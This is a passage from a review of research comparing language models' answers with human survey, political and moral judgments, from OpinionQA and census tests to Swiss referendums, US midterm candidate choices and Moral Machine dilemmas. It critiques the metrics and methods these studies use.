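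The model picked the public's most popular answer, but a respondent who chose at random would score better. Choosing at random puts 25% on each option, which makes the gaps 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 and the score about 0.83. The table adds a model that always picks the second option. KL divergence here is measured from the model to the public, because it is infinite for both models in the other direction.

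| Answers | Agreement score (best: 1) | One minus Jensen–Shannon (best: 1) | KL divergence (best: 0) | Squared difference (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97/3/0/0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.105 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.028 |

The model that always picks the second option is a perfect match by squared difference, because its average answer happens to equal the public's, even though 70% of the public chose something else. It also has a better agreement score than the first model, because the second option is nearer the middle of the public's answers. But it ranks last on the two measures that ignore the order of the options.

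A low score can therefore mean that a model disagrees with the public or only that its answers vary too little. A person picked at random from this public, who gives the same answer every time, would score 0.64 on average, slightly below the first model. Giving such consistent answers is a serious fault in a model meant to replace a thousand survey respondents, but much less clearly a fault in a chatbot answering by default.

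The example also shows that a score of 0.8 means little by itself. A useful lower reference point is the score of random answers, which *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports next to its models' results. The upper reference point is how closely people's answers match other people's. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split the human answers to each of two psychological questionnaires in half and found Wasserstein distances of 0.05 and 0.03 between the halves. The average distances between simulated and human answers were 0.19 and 0.07. On the first questionnaire, the distance ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 for the middle 95% of set-ups, so a favourable choice of settings could make a model look as close to people as people are to each other.

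The gap between a uniform guess and the best achievable result can be small. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), a uniform guess had a distance of about 0.2 and the best achievable distance was about 0.1, so a model could improve on guessing by only about 0.1 on a scale that nominally runs from 0 to 1.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. They then computed three measures.

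Representativeness is the agreement score between a model's default answers and those of the whole US public, or of one group. Steerability is the same score after the prompt has told the model which group to answer for. The team tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. For each question, they tried three ways of describing the group and kept the best result, which tends to raise the scores. Consistency is the share of the dataset's 23 topics on which the group closest to the model is also the group closest to it overall.

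By the first measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Steering modestly raised the scores of all but one model, and models that had matched some groups better than others still did. Consistency was low, from 0.39 to 0.62. For example, text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion.

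OpenAI's tuned models were less representative than its base models. In a check with the answer options shuffled, the large base model davinci scored 0.804 and the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.682. The main reason, as in the worked example, is that text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option, giving it more than 0.99 on most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%, which is higher than among real Democrats.

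To separate which answer a group favors from how much its members disagree, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions until almost all of each group's answers fell on its most popular option. The model text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates well. It reproduced the majority view among liberals but not the minority views. A study that looked only at the most popular answers would have found it highly representative of Democrats.

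The model ada scored highest in the shuffled check, at 0.814. With 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it was the smallest of the nine, about 1/500 the size of davinci. It was also the only model that steering did not improve. Its high score probably came from answers that were close to random, and therefore well spread out, rather than from a better understanding of American opinion.

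Scores differed much less between groups than between models. The model text-davinci-003 scored 0.718 with Democrats and 0.679 with Republicans, while ada scored 0.804 and 0.805. By this score, ada was closer to Democrats than text-davinci-003 was. A statement such as "this model is closest to liberals" can therefore be based on a difference of a few hundredths of a point, and it doesn't show whether the model is close to liberals in absolute terms.

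### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues extended the method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, whose 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). They tested one chat-tuned model from Anthropic. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. As in OpinionQA, the model sometimes put nearly all its probability on one option. On the question about democracy and the economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, far below the share of people who chose it in any of the three countries.

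The team also asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. On average, its answers became most similar to that country's, but it made some crude errors. When the prompt named Russia, the model's probability of calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians gave that answer. Another 42% of Russians called it acceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5%.

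Durmus and colleagues found that asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make their model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues tested newer models and found that matching the language to the country improved agreement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Several differences in method could explain the conflicting results. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions and then measured the probability it gave each option, while Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations and had the models write out percentages.

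Liu and colleagues kept OpinionQA's agreement score, so their results roughly update that study. GPT-5 had the highest average score across the 66 countries and regions, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Its answers were not especially close to China's, although its developer is Chinese.

These scores look much better than those of text-davinci-003, but the improvement isn't all due to better models, because written percentages are naturally less concentrated on one answer than option probabilities. Liu and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline than random answers, the average of the human distributions over all countries. This average matched most countries, including Chile, better than DeepSeek-R1 did. A high score with Chile therefore isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about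 Chileans in particular.

### Census questions and the uniform baseline

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested the suspicion that random-looking answers earn good scores. They gave 43 models 25 questions about matters such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. The questions came from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The human answers came from about 3.2 million respondents, which makes them an unusually solid reference.

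The first problem was that the option letters affected the models' answers. Even when the researchers shuffled the options, all the models chose the letter A more or less often than an even split would give, which the paper calls A-bias. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "Yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, which is 88% "Yes" after rescaling the two to sum to 100%. With "No" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, which is only 16% "Yes". Averaging the two orders gives 52% "Yes", while in the census most people answer "No".

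Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this correction to every question, averaging over all orders of the options or a large sample of them. They then measured how evenly the answers were spread, using entropy on a scale where 1 means all options are equally likely. The base models of every size scored almost exactly 1 on every question. The census answers ranged from nearly even on sex to very lopsided on recent births.

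Chat-tuned models spread their answers less evenly across the options, but the answers were generally no closer to the census, although tuning seemed to bring models above 70 billion parameters closer. By KL divergence, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

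If a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it will appear closest to whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. This explains much of what Santurkar and colleagues reported about base models. Moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, whom the base models seemed to represent best, have the most evenly spread answers in their demographic categories. The over-65s and the widowed, whom all the models seemed to represent badly, have the least evenly spread answers in theirs.

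Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal lean of tuned models could also be an artefact of response habits, but their argument is weaker here. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in random order, and text-davinci-003 was still closer to Democrats (0.703) than to Republicans (0.656). A preference for certain letters would not easily produce that gap over 1,498 shuffled questions. The census questions are also an odd test of opinion because they ask for facts about "this person", about whom the model knows nothing. A model that cannot know a stranger's sex may still have a stable stance on abortion. The newest systems Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested were versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results may not hold for current models. Their lasting contribution is a check that researchers can run on any model, by shuffling the options and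 seeing whether the answers are closer to people's than to an even split.

### Matching averages, mismatched people

Libovický's study found that the result depends on how the model generates its answers, and that even a close match on every question can hide a difference. Libovický gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small chat-tuned models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The models answered either with a number alone or after step-by-step reasoning. The software either always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding) or used ordinary sampling. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire and counted as one respondent.

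For Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, the mean squared difference from the US public varied by a factor of more than eight:

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

By the same measure, the distance is 0.009 between Americans and Britons, 0.022 between Britons and Czechs, and 0.046 between Americans and Iranians. Depending on the settings, the model is either as close to Americans as Britons are to Czechs or about four times as far from Americans as Iranians are. Reasoning made the match worse with greedy decoding and better with sampling.

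The choice of formula also affected whether a change appeared to bring a model closer to human opinion. When Meta's LLaMA 3 answered with only a number, switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced its squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised its KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Libovický also found that the squared difference needed about 100 samples to settle and KL divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten samples.

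All of these measures treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický therefore computed the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the surveys and across conversations for the models. The self-correlation distance compares two of the resulting correlation tables and grows with the squared differences between corresponding cells.

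The self-correlation distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 (Germany and China) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Mistral with reasoning and sampling had an excellent squared difference of 0.022, but its self-correlation distance from the US public was 1.62. LLaMA 3 with the same settings had a worse squared difference, 0.059, but a smaller self-correlation distance, 1.29. No model tested in English came closer to the US pattern than 1.17.

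Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated with one another, with an overall strength of 2.80 compared with 1.66 for Americans. That difference alone guarantees a distance of at least 1.14, so the model may link many of the right questions but too strongly. The set-up could explain part of this, because the model could see its earlier answers in the conversation and may have stayed consistent with them. However, people in an interview also remember what they have said.

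Such exaggeration may not matter to someone who only wants to know what share of Americans hold a view. But a researcher who used the same simulated respondents to study how religious views relate to views on working mothers would probably find a much stronger link than exists among real people.

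## Political questions: what questionnaires, candidate choices and referendum votes show

Political parties are convenient to compare models with because they publish their positions and vote on the record. In many countries, voters can use a voting advice application, a website that ranks parties by how well they match the user's answers to questions about a few dozen policies. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and see which parties its answers match best.

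### Questionnaires

In 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT 630 statements from voting advice applications and found a left-libertarian and pro-environmental lean. That year, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them placed it on the left. Rozado later tested 24 conversational models, most of which came out left of centre on both economic and social questions, according to a review of this work in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*.

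Later studies mostly agree that models lean left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application, and found that models agreed most with left-leaning parties. The lean was strongest in the larger models and changed with the language of the questions.

Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares models with individual politicians. Before the 2023 election to the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, candidates answered 75 questions on the website Smartvote, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler used 67 of the questions and the answers of 184 elected members from the six main parties. The other eight questions were about distributing a budget, so leaving them out removed some of the topics on which left and right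 differ most. The models received the questions in German, with arguments for and against, and chose between "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no".

Barmettler placed the models using principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions that best summarise how a group's answers differ. The first dimension, calculated from the politicians' answers alone, put the parties almost exactly in their usual left-to-right order. All 66 models were in a small area to the left of parliament's centre. The average model was closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre, two parties in the middle of the Swiss spectrum, so the lean was moderate. Along the left-right dimension, the models differed less from one another than politicians do within four of the six parties. Barmettler found no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones.

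The models were significantly to the left of parliament in 9 of 13 policy areas. The four exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and the media.

Ordinary readers also see a political lean in models' answers. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions, according to Stanford's business school. *AI’s Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, reports that readers rated Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025.

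A Washington Post test of six newer models in 2026 had a similar result. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Grok also leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

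### Swiss referendums

Swiss citizens also vote several times a year on specific proposals. The government sends them a booklet about each one, and most parties recommend voting yes or no. Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 federal proposals that were put to voters between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, the models were given only the booklet's short summary, in German, and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models.

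For each model, Barmettler calculated a rank correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and the model's agreement with them. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means it rises with every step. The eight models averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, although no single model's referendum value was statistically significant. On the referendums, five of the eight agreed most with the Centre party. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

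A model's Smartvote position also did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). Barmettler concludes that the left lean found in earlier research depends on the instrument, and that models may endorse progressive principles without supporting the corresponding policies.

But more than the concreteness of the questions changed between the two tests:

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
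|---|---|---|
| Questions | 67 policy proposals | 48 proposals put to a national vote |
| Answer options | Four | Two |
| Human reference | Answers of 184 politicians | Official party recommendations |
| Arguments in the prompt | For and against | None in the main version |
| Average correlation (eight models) | −0.77 | +0.34 |

The correlation of −0.25 is based on only eight models, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.55. The models' Smartvote positions were also too close together to predict much from. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model that is further left on Smartvote also votes further left. The shift towards the centre is better supported, because all eight models moved in that direction.

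Barmettler argues that the change of scale cannot explain the shift, because reducing four answer options to two lowers agreement overall but should not change which side a model agrees with most. However, Barmettler concedes that the effect of the scale can't be fully separated from a real change in behaviour. Scoring the Smartvote answers as plain yes or no would partly solve this problem, but the two tests would still cover different subjects and use different human references.

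A more serious problem is that GPT-5.4, which voted with the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, may have learned many of the outcomes from news reports in its training data. Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the majority. But the paper gives figures for only two models, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, and only eight of the votes took place after each model's release. Llama agreed with the majority in 75% of the earlier votes and 62.5% of the later ones, but eight votes are too few to tell whether the drop is real.

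A model that had memorised the results and always voted with the majority would look centrist. Its agreement with each party would equal the share of referendums in which that party was on the winning side, and parties near the centre can be expected to win most often. Barmettler therefore seems mistaken to argue that knowing who won does not determine which party a model agrees with, and that even perfect recall of the results would not explain the shift. GPT-5.4 almost always voted with the majority, so its apparent centrism could come from remembering how the Swiss voted or from judging the proposals much as they did. The other models matched the majority less often, in Grok's case only 60% of the time, so memory cannot be the whole explanation for them.

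Barmettler favors the explanation that models become more cautious once a proposal has concrete costs, but the study's design supports this only weakly. The models read arguments on both sides for Smartvote but not in the main referendum test, though most of their votes stayed the same when they received the full booklet with its arguments. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is also a concrete policy, so the contrast between principle and practice is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

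### Models that mostly vote No

Two of the eight models rejected most of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 and Mistral Large on 8, while none of the others differed significantly from an even split. Barmettler classified a yes vote as progressive on 23 proposals and conservative on 17. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was progressive and 94% of those where it was conservative. Mistral voted no on 78% and 88%.

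A model that rejects most referendum proposals can appear to hold a political position. Left-wing Swiss parties recommend change more often, so the model will agree with them less, regardless of the proposals' content. Barmettler interprets the pattern as aversion to change, but it could also be a response style, a bias towards the word "no".

Mistral's votes in the other languages suggest a response style, since a real preference for the status quo should not depend so much on the language. It voted yes on 17% of proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. Mistral refused many of the Romansh questions, but counting those refusals as no would still leave the figure at about 48%. Grok's share of yes votes stayed between 6% and 17% in all four languages. It rose to 25% in German when Grok saw the whole booklet, although it also refused more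 questions in that version. Aversion to change is therefore a more plausible explanation for Grok, but a direct test would need proposals worded so that "yes" keeps the existing law.

### Votes in other parliaments

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* compared models with parties on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary votes. The models saw each motion's proposed action but not its justification, and voted for or against it (or abstained, in Spain). In all three countries they agreed most with left-wing parties and least with parties on the right, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox, so voting on concrete proposals did not make them centrist here.

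The researchers also used the models' votes to estimate where experts on European parties would place them. The models came out moderately left of centre. In the Netherlands, their position on social and cultural questions was closer to that of Christian democratic parties than to that of the progressive left. The models were therefore less left-wing than the left-wing parties they strongly agreed with.

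In a further experiment, the researchers told the models which party had proposed each motion but kept the motions the same. Naming a right-wing party tended to lower support, most consistently with GPT-4o mini. A model's vote can therefore depend partly on which party proposed the motion, which is a different kind of political lean from preferring certain policies.

These results don't clearly contradict the Swiss ones, because the models were older and mostly small (mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters). A tendency to vote "for" could also have contributed. If left-wing parties supported more of the motions, a model that approved most motions would agree most with those parties. Similarly, a model that rejected most proposals in Switzerland would agree least with left-wing parties there.

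*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which includes newer models, placed 42 models on the same map as 1,327 members of the US Congress, based on how the members voted on real bills and how the models would have voted. As a group, the models were liberal on civil rights and social justice but moderate on the issues that divide the parties. Their positions on those issues spanned nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. GPT 5.4 was among the most conservative, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, was among the most liberal.

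This ordering is the reverse of what Exler and colleagues found with the German questionnaire, where larger models were further left. It also suggests that the European and Swiss results may differ partly because the researchers used different generations of models. Recent models look more moderate on real legislation than on questionnaires, but no study has yet tested old and new models on the same policies in both formats.

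### Choosing a candidate

Voting for a candidate is different because it combines many issues with a party label and a person. On 21 October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, whom to vote for in each of 479 races in the US midterm elections. It told them to name one candidate without hedging, gave them only the name of the race, and let them search the web. Each model answered every question three times.

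The headline figures, 97% Democrats for GPT and 92% Republicans for Grok, count only answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. Refusals were common even though the prompt required a choice. The counts below come from Convovo's public data, as reported by 林 (2026) in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
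| Remaining answers, such as independents | 13 | 24 |

GPT chose a Democrat in 75% of its 1,437 answers, and Grok chose a Republican in 66% of its 1,437. The local electorate made little difference to these choices. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report on the test.

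OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. A spokesperson said this "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The objection is sound for ChatGPT, since the consumer app refused Convovo's question. In a separate study, the app endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

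The model behind the app may still have a lean even when the app refuses to answer. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, later used simple prompts to get recommendations from both consumer apps, and they largely matched the earlier results. Parikh also argues that a lean could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Other companies also build products on the developer interface, where OpenAI's settings for ChatGPT do not apply.

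The two models' choices may have different causes. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh turned off web search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%.

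The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, since its preference persisted without search results. The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because three choices are too few to reveal a preference. A larger run over all 479 races had the same problem, since Grok refused all three times in 441 of them. As 林 points out, this test changed two things at once by removing web search and supplying names and parties.

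Two other facts complicate the explanation. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers had not written and could not see, and that may have included instructions. Also, *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used for information about the Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times, so its searches do not always favor conservative sources.

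Grok's results are hard to sum up with one label. American readers rated it the most left-wing model of 2025, and it leaned left in the Washington Post's test. It rejected almost every Swiss proposal, progressive or conservative. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Swedish study of writing tasks, it was further right than five other models on several issues, including immigration and the punishment of young offenders. It also chose Republican candidates. Some of this variation may reflect real changes between versions of Grok, but the tasks also differed, so it would be a mistake to average the results into one position for "Grok".

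### Explanations for the lean

One explanation is that models learn a political lean from the text they are trained on. The most direct evidence comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which examined three models whose training data are public: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers drew large samples of documents and had two language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political lean, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. A check based on the known leanings of news outlets instead of a classifier found an imbalance in the same direction in the three datasets it covered.

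Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers in eight policy areas, such as migration, welfare and the environment. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting advice applications, each in 72 combinations of wording and instructions. The models generally favoured a policy most in the areas where the documents did. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was already about 0.9 for the OLMo 3 base model, before any training as a chatbot.

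Each of these correlations rests on only eight points. The pretraining datasets were also so similar (their average correlation was 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The results are consistent with training text causing the lean, but they can't establish it, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. That would require training otherwise identical models on text with a different political balance.

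The similarity of the datasets could explain why Chinese and Western models gave such similar answers to Smartvote. Barmettler argues from those answers that pretraining text is unlikely to be the cause, but we would expect them if large collections of web text have much the same political balance wherever they come from. Ceron and colleagues looked mainly at English data, so it is uncertain how far this applies to Chinese developers.

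A second explanation is the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, including human feedback. Faulborn and colleagues found that chat-tuned models were further left than their base versions, and Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports the same tendency. Rozado suggests that the people who rate responses may be following prevailing cultural norms or guessing what their employer wants, so the shift could happen without the company intending it.

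Rozado also notes that noisy answers may pull base models' scores towards the centre, so some of the apparent shift during tuning could come from the model learning to answer clearly. The OLMo 3 data suggest that the content of the tuning data also contributed. In the example dialogues used to tune the model, left-leaning documents were more than six times as common as right-leaning ones, a much greater imbalance than in the pretraining data. However, the base model's stances already leaned the same way, so in this one model family tuning seems to have strengthened the lean rather than created it.

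Developers can also change a model's answers deliberately, most simply through the system prompt. In July 2025, Grok's developer added an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune that users then complained that the chatbot's answers leaned right, and that one user received an answer saying that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". These were individual examples, not a systematic comparison of answers before and after the change.

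Experiments confirm that such instructions strongly affect models' answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* put political personas into the system prompts of seven models and found that the persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in their economic and social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. Because some of the personas were extreme, a large effect of persona was almost guaranteed. Still, Gab's Arya leaned left despite its maker's stated aims, so a maker's intentions or a general commitment to conservative principles may not be enough to make a model lean right. The Decoder suggested that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots or from their outputs, which could also be true of Arya.

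Buyl and colleagues make the broadest claim, that models reflect the ideology of their creators. They base it on models' descriptions and ratings of political figures, collected in the six official UN languages. Models from US companies, prompted in English, were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues also found significant differences in progressive values among the American models.

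These differences between regions are strong evidence that where a model comes from can matter. They can be consistent with Barmettler's finding that Chinese and Western models agree on Swiss domestic policy, because a government that cares how a chatbot describes Hong Kong activists has little reason to care what it says about Swiss pensions. But the American and Chinese models were compared in different languages, and language alone also shifted the ratings. Models from different regions probably also learn from different text.

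Above all, Buyl and colleagues measured the models' views, not their creators'. "Creators" could mean a company's owner, its engineers, the people who rate responses or the government that regulates it, and these groups may disagree. Elon Musk has donated more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Bot Mutiny, and Grok 4.7's choices match that preference. But Musk also owned Grok's developer in 2025, when Americans rated Grok the most left-wing model.

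## Moral questions: dilemmas, moral foundations and everyday judgments

Moral questions have no party manifestos or roll-call votes to compare models' answers with, so researchers have mostly used tests that psychologists wrote for people. The tests range from statements about obedience to stories about runaway trolleys. The human answers used for comparison also vary by test, and may come from a representative sample of Americans or from self-selected visitors to a website. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. Agreeing with people doesn't make a model's verdict right, but these comparisons can reveal habits that its developers did not intend.

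### Moral foundations

Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory in the 2000s. It sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to each. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and in the other they rate how far they agree with statements. A typical statement about harm is "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged." One about authority describes a soldier who disagrees with an order but obeys it out of duty.

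In American studies, liberals agree more than conservatives with the statements about harm and fairness, and conservatives agree more with the rest, so the questionnaire can serve as an indirect political test. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) used it this way with four models, all now old: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and a version of the open model Vicuna. The models rated statements of this kind first without an assigned perspective, then from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative, and then as fictional people such as a 61-year-old hardware store owner in Iowa. The paper compared their ratings with those of volunteers in a 2009 study, 1,174 of them liberal and 500 conservative.

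The table gives the size of the gap between the models' average and the human average on a six-point scale, with the four models pooled.

| Foundation | Default vs liberals | Default vs conservatives | Told to be liberal vs liberals | Told to be conservative vs conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
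| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

By default, the models were closer to liberals on harm and fairness and closer to conservatives on the other three moral foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models had no consistent lean. But they also found that the models agreed with every kind of statement more than people did, which alone would produce this pattern. A model that agrees with statements about purity more than either group does must be closer to conservatives, because they agree with those statements more than liberals do. For the same reason, it would be closer to liberals on harm.

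Smith-Vaniz and colleagues find it surprising that the models' default answers differed significantly from their answers as conservatives only on fairness. The habit of agreeing, rather than an underlying conservatism, could also explain this result. When playing conservatives, the models also agreed with all five kinds of statement more than real conservatives did, and two sets of answers that are nearly all "agree" will look alike. Adding reversed statements, as Faulborn and colleagues did with political items, would help to distinguish a habit of agreeing from a moral outlook.

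The models were much better at playing liberals than conservatives. Giving the conservative persona a biography reduced the gap with real conservatives on harm and fairness but increased it to 1.38 points on both authority and purity, where the models again scored higher. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suspect stereotyping. They also wonder whether the human data included too few conservatives, but 500 people are enough for a fairly precise average. The use of volunteers is a more serious problem, as is the age of the data, because American conservatives may have changed since 2009. Some of the personas are also odd, such as a liberal constructed from US survey data who runs a start-up in Singapore.

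In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models, including GPT-5.2, to endorse or reject a moral value and then gave them the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10. Endorsing care (the harm foundation) instead of rejecting it moved the models an average of 5.8 points to the left and 3.7 points towards the libertarian end. Endorsing authority moved them 2.9 points to the right and 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end. A habit of agreeing can't explain shifts in opposite directions, so the models have evidently learned which moral and political views tend to go together, which is separate from whatever moral stance they take by default.

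### Self-driving cars

The Moral Machine was an online experiment about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. In a typical case, the car can go straight and kill an elderly pedestrian, or swerve and kill a young one. Millions of people around the world chose whom to save, and Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018.

The scenarios vary nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they are human, and whether they are obeying the law. Researchers calculate how much each factor changes a character's chance of being saved. If participants save the young character 70% of the time and the elderly one 30%, the score for age is 0.4. A score of 0 means age makes no difference, and 1 means participants always save the young character.

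The human sample is very large but not representative. Of the about 464,000 users who also answered a survey about themselves, most were under 30, and more were men than women.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often more extreme. As with survey questions, part of that difference probably comes from comparing a model that gives the same answer every time with an average of people who disagree.

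The answer format can also affect how models respond to such dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They also found that the way earlier researchers had presented the options biased the results, and concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

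Models also give different answers when they play different people. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. The models answered without a persona and as 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as a conservative and a progressive. The researchers treated each persona's nine scores as a point in nine-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance between the two points in each pair. They did the same for the matching groups of real participants.

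| Pair | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Female and male | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Western and Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

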